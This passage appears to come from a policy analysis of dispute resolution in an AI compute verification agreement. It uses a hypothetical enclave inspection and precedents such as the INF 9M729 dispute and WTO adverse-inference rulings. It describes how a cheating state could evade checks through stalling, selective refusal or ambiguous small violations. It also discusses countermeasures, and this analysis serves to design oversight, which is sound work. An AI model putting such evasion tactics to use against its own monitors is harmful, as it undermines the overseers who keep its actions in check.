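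The inspectors, none of them from either state, get in five days later. The chips in that group of servers are the declared type, and the seals are intact. They also find a maintenance ticket showing that, on the afternoon before the four records, a technician installed a 3-gigabyte software package on those servers and no others.

State A says the package changed the program that sorts requests into batches, which would explain the batches of 37. State B points out that 3 gigabytes is too small for a full copy of the model but large enough for an adapter, a file of adjustments that changes how a model behaves. Two technicians, interviewed separately, say they installed what the model team sent and never opened it.

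State B asks State A to load the package into the enclave and rerun the four records with it. State A refuses and instead offers a signed statement from its engineers. It says the agreed program would need changes to load the package, and a changed program could leak the design of its model. The inspectors write in their report that the package exists, that State A withheld it, and that they could not establish what was in it.

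## What happens if the dispute is never settled?

After the inspectors' report, the two states still have four failed records, a software package that State A won't open, and no further step that both accept. Unless the agreement has a rule for disputes that can't be settled, somebody has to decide what happens next.

### Who can decide?

The two states could take the dispute to a joint commission. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), the 1972 Soviet-American agreements on missile defences and long-range missiles had consultative bodies for compliance questions, as did several later treaties. A joint commission can meet in private, so no outsider has to see either side's secrets. It can also end a dispute without deciding who was right. In the 1970s, Soviet officials complained that American crews were working on missile silos under large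 shelters, which hid the work from satellites. The United States let nobody look underneath, but in 1977 it roughly halved the size of the shelters.

A commission in which two parties have equal say can't rule against either of them, and it does nothing if neither calls a meeting. Baker and colleagues cite an older arms control study that recommended a permanent commission of qualified experts to take up every ambiguity promptly.

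The IAEA's neutral secretariat reports what its inspectors found, and a board of 35 governments votes on how to respond. In 1993, the board found North Korea in breach 51 days after the first request for a special inspection, but Syria's case took years. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. Inspectors visited the site in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused them a second visit. In May 2011, the secretariat concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. The board then found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

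A board can also close a question without a full answer. In December 2015, the IAEA's secretariat reported that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Iran denied this, but the board closed the matter that month, clearing the way for the nuclear deal agreed in July to take effect.

Governments take trade disputes at the World Trade Organization to arbitral panels, which are small groups of independent people who hear both sides and give reasons for their ruling. Under WTO rules, a panel may consult a group of experts that excludes officials of the disputing governments. The experts may read confidential material that the other side never sees, but whoever supplied it must then provide a summary without the secrets. Both sides may comment on a draft of the experts' report, which is only advisory.

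| Who decides | Speed | Secrecy | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commission | Fast if both states want to meet, otherwise years | Only the two states take part | Neither can be overruled, so there may be no decision |
| Neutral secretariat | Depends on access to the evidence | A few outsiders may see secrets | Its findings look impartial but don't bind anyone |
| Voting council | Weeks to years | Many governments receive a report | The loser can blame the other side's allies |
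| Arbitral panel | Months to years | Panel members or their experts may see secrets | Reasons help, but the loser may still not comply |

For two rivals, the best combination seems to be a commission with a deadline, followed by a panel. The panel should get a question it can answer without opening the package, such as whether State A had a good reason to refuse a particular test, rather than what was in the package.

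### The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It still allowed missiles of that range on ships and aircraft, and either country could test those from a fixed launcher on land. The United States began raising concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Its public report neither identified the missile nor gave any evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

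The fullest public version of the charge came more than four years later, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said that Russia had first tested the missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either test alone could pass as legal. The charge therefore depended on showing that both tests used the same missile, and Washington was reluctant to reveal how it knew.

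In RFE/RL's *Impasse Over U.S.-Russia Nuclear Treaty Hardens As Washington Threatens 'Countermeasures'*, Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said Russia already had enough information to identify the missile. She called its requests for more a "fishing expedition" to find out what the Americans knew and how. Russia called the information unconvincing. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told RFE/RL that a government making such a strong public allegation should have something to show for it.

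The United States released details slowly. Arms Control Today reported that in 2017 the State Department disclosed what kinds of evidence it had given Russia, including the internal name of the launcher vehicle and the companies involved. The evidence also included the coordinates of tests. Late that year, the United States published the missile's name, 9M729. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only after that, and said its range was below the treaty's lower limit.

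The treaty's Special Verification Commission, which either country could convene, had last met in 2003. Gottemoeller thought a meeting would be pointless while Russia denied that the missile existed. Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member, replied that a meeting would at least put Russia's refusal on record. Washington eventually called one for 15 and 16 November 2016 (Reif, 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*), and another followed in December 2017.

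At the second meeting, the United States reportedly gave Russia the serial number of a missile and the date and place of its launch. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Russia answered that the tests were legal under a clause on cruise missiles not meant for use on land. That defence is hard to reconcile with the claim that the 9M729 had never flown far enough to break the limit, unless Russia was talking about a different missile.

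Mayhew and colleagues blame the treaty's collapse largely on the failure to make full use of the commission. They advise governments to use such bodies early and in private, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public. But the two sides also talked outside the commission. VOA counted more than 30 bilateral meetings at which the United States raised the violation, and six meetings of technical experts, including the two commission sessions. Despite these meetings, the two sides never agreed on a test that could show which of them was right.

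The Moscow Times (2018) published a proposal for Russia to show a 9M729 missile to American experts under procedures worked out in the commission. The experts would examine whatever determined the missile's range, such as the size of its fuel tanks, while Russia kept unrelated secrets covered.

On 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile. In return, it wanted the United States to demonstrate that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles, as Russia alleged they could. The United States refused and said it would accept only the destruction of the missile, its launchers and the supporting infrastructure.

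Russia held the display anyway on 23 January, for journalists and foreign military attachés, but American and NATO officials stayed away. Russia showed the missile's canister and said the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older, legal missile because it carried a larger warhead and guidance system. Officers also said that every test of a surface-to-surface missile at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within the limit, which contradicted the American account.

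Andrea Thompson, the American negotiator, argued that inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could fly. She was right about a missile shown in its closed canister, because nobody could measure the fuel tank. An exhibition of the kind proposed in The Moscow Times would have revealed more, but Russia would have chosen the missile on show, so the experts would still have had to trust that it was the type flown in the tests.

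President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. Coats gave his account of the evidence almost six weeks later. Both countries suspended their participation on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the missile at his country, and a Ukrainian source said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is right, the American claim about the missile's range was correct, but the confirmation came six years after the treaty lapsed.

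### What should an unexplained fail count as?

The INF Treaty had no rule for unresolved accusations, so the United States had to either tolerate the missile or leave the treaty. An AI agreement could set a default in advance, but each obvious default can be exploited.

The agreement could treat an unresolved fail as a violation until State A disproves it. This default spares State B a long argument, but State A may be able to clear itself only by revealing the secret that the enclave was protecting. The default would also often be wrong, since about 71% of the months with four or more fails are honest under the earlier assumptions that allow for common-mode errors. State B would benefit from every false fail, which would make hiding bugs in the program even more tempting. An honest State A might leave the agreement, since it could lose a dispute without doing anything wrong.

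If the default is that a failed check only triggers further steps, neither state is penalized while the cause is unknown. A cheating State A could cooperate with the easier steps, refuse the last one and carry on. State B could keep asking questions to learn a little more about State A's work from each answer. In the INF dispute, accusations similarly led to meetings and then more meetings until the United States withdrew from the treaty.

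An unexplained fail could expire after a fixed time, say six months, so that an honest state isn't left under a suspicion it can't remove. But a cheating state would then only have to hold out for six months, and claims of bugs and arguments over experts can use up most of that time. State B, knowing its case would soon expire, would be tempted to go public early.

Stalling would bring much less benefit if an accusation expired only when the accused state cooperated. If State A took every agreed step and the failed check was still unexplained, the accusation would lapse after a year, though the failure would still count towards State B's long-term total. If State A refused a step, the countdown would pause until it complied. State B would have to list at the start every step it wanted, so that it could not keep a case open by adding new ones.

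### When does a refusal count as evidence?

Stopping the clock leaves open what a refusal proves. Courts sometimes draw an adverse inference, meaning they conclude that evidence a party withheld would have hurt its case. In 1999, in the *Canada–Aircraft* dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals against panel rulings, considered when this is justified.

Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising exports of regional aircraft. One claim concerned a Canadian government lender's role in financing a sale to ASA, an American airline. The panel asked Canada for the terms. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had to make a plausible case before the panel could ask, and that the panel's procedures would not protect confidential business information.

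In its WTO report, the Appellate Body rejected both arguments. If a government could refuse such requests, it could stop a panel from finding the facts. A government also may not judge for itself whether the other side has made a plausible case. As for secrecy, Canada had proposed the confidentiality procedures itself, and the panel had made only one change to them. Canada had also asked for the same procedures on appeal, which the judges found "curious".

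Brazil still lost this point. The judges wrote that an adverse inference must follow reasonably from all the facts and is not a punishment for refusing to supply information. The panel had declined to infer a subsidy because Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was cheaper than the market rate. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it let the panel's finding of "not proven" stand. Brazil was free to bring a new case and did, complaining that Canada had again refused to supply details. Canada replied that much of the information was commercially sensitive. Brazil eventually won the right to retaliate with trade measures worth $385 million, compared with the $5.2 billion it had sought. By then the two countries had been in dispute over aircraft for more than six years, according to Research Money's *WTO rules against Canada in aircraft dispute*.

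Older rulings also allow for genuine secrets. The Appellate Body cited a claims commission between Mexico and the United States that would take an "unexplained" failure to produce evidence into account. It also cited the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on indirect evidence about mines in Albanian waters because Albania controlled the area. In the same case, Britain refused to produce its own naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events showed.

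Whether it is fair to infer guilt from a refusal depends on how often an honest state would refuse the same request. Suppose State B thinks State A is as likely to be guilty as innocent. If a guilty state would refuse to load the package 95% of the time, and an honest state with a valuable model design would refuse 60% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of guilt only to 61%. Suppose the states then find a test that reveals only two bits, and an honest state would refuse it just 5% of the time. If a guilty state would still refuse 95% of the time, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

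So State B should have to offer a safe test before it can hold a refusal against State A. Similarly, in some cases under the WTO's agreement on subsidies, a panel must consider advice on whether the requests for information were reasonable and how hard the parties tried to comply before it draws an adverse inference. The panel also shouldn't normally seek out missing evidence that would help the party whose unreasonable refusal caused the gap. Under such a rule, State A could not refuse to open the package and later disclose only the parts that supported its story.

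State A has a better excuse than Canada had. Canada rejected protections that it had designed, whereas State A approved the enclave for one program and is objecting to a changed version of that program. State A's excuse weakens once it has had a chance to write or review the changes.

Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat a party that won't cooperate. The agreement could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a breach. The second option seems fairer, because an honest state can accept a known penalty to protect a valuable secret without anyone declaring it a cheat. But the penalty must exceed what a cheat would gain, or a state could still benefit from cheating and then refusing to cooperate.

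### Responses that can be undone

While the cause is unknown, State A may be innocent, so the first responses should be easy to reverse. Extra sampling is the mildest. State B could take 3,000 more records from the suspect group of servers alone. If 1% of that group's work were forbidden, about 30 of those records would fail, compared with 0.3 if State A were honest. Baker and colleagues note that the burden of closer investigation also gives the inspected party a reason to be careful from the start. But extra sampling can't recover evidence that is already gone, and a cheating state may stop its forbidden work when the sampling begins.

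**Pauses.** In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the inspecting party demand that the other side switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during an investigation. They warn that this could be expensive. At their figure of $2 an hour for a leading chip, a 60-day pause would cost about $2.9 million for 1,000 chips, $29 million for a data centre of 10,000, and $576 million for 20 such data centres. Pausing only the disputed servers is therefore much easier to accept, although State A could move the forbidden work elsewhere. State B also shouldn't be able to impose a pause alone. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, because a state could otherwise use a tool for checking a rival as a weapon against it.

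**Matching steps.** State B could pause an equal number of its own chips for as long as State A's were off. This would discourage frivolous accusations and show that State B was not using the pause to get ahead. It works less well if one state needs its chips much more than the other, because the less dependent state would lose little by making such accusations.

**Partial penalties.** A cheat could commit many small violations and keep each one ambiguous. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. In the earlier example, State A gained 1 by cheating and lost 2 if caught, and the three-fail rule detected cheating 64% of the time. Suppose State A can turn three-quarters of those detections into disputes that nobody can settle. If unsettled disputes carry no penalty, its expected loss falls from 1.28 to 0.32, which is less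 than the gain. Applying half the penalty to unsettled disputes raises the expected loss to 0.80, still less than the gain. Applying three-quarters of the penalty raises it to 1.04, just above the gain.

An honest State A would face the same three-quarters penalty whenever a bug caused failed checks that nobody could explain. The penalty should therefore be reversible, such as a deposit held by the third party or a temporary cut in how much computing State A may use.

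### Evidence from outside the agreement

State B may also get information from spies, satellites or intercepted messages. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among the ways to verify an agreement, but warn that it is more adversarial than the others and harder for third parties to check. In the 9M729 dispute, for example, Russia may have wanted to hide what the missile could do, and the United States didn't want to reveal how it got its information, so each had a reason to withhold evidence the other needed.

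It seems reasonable to let intelligence start an investigation but not settle one. State B would have to tell State A enough to answer the charge, such as a place, a date and the suspected work. If State B agreed, the third party could examine the rest in confidence and State A would receive a summary without the secrets, much as the WTO's expert rules provide. State B could hand over a hash of its evidence when it makes the accusation, so that it couldn't quietly change its case after hearing State A's reply.

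### Two endings to the running example

The inspectors recorded the package's hash before they left, so State A can't replace the package unnoticed. The third party appoints a panel of three experts and allows 30 days for the case. State A switches off the disputed servers, and State B switches off an equal number of its own. The panel has to decide whether the enclave could test the package without exposing the design of State A's model.

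It decides that this is possible. State A would write the code that loads the package, and State B would review it. The enclave would then report whether all four records now match and whether the rerun used any model weights other than the approved ones.

The dispute is settled when State A accepts and the enclave returns yes to the first question and no to the second. The package contained software and no adapter. State A had installed it without updating the log, so the enclave had been rerunning the records with the wrong software. The harmless records passed at every batch size because both states had made them with the software listed in State A's log.

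Both states were wrong, because the agreed program handled batches of 37 correctly and State A had not run an altered model. The panel records an innocent breach of the logging rules, both states switch their servers back on, and State A agrees to log every package by its hash before installing it.

State A lets the 30 days pass without settling the dispute. The panel finds its refusal unjustified, because the test it turned down would have revealed only two bits. The panel infers that the result would probably have hurt State A's case, but it records the four fails as unexplained rather than as a proven violation. State A's servers stay off while State B's go back on, the extra sampling continues, and State A forfeits three-quarters of its deposit. In the fourth month, State A offers to show the panel only the part of the package that sorts requests into batches. The panel refuses, because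 the dispute is about the part left out.

State B now has to decide whether to leave the agreement. It may think State A is 95% likely to have cheated, but leaving would end the checks on all 20 data centres because of one group of servers. State B stays as long as sampling elsewhere finds no problems. If State A still has the package, it can take the test at any time and recover its deposit if the answers clear it. If State A has deleted the package, the agreement counts the loss as a failed challenge, as it does a missing record.
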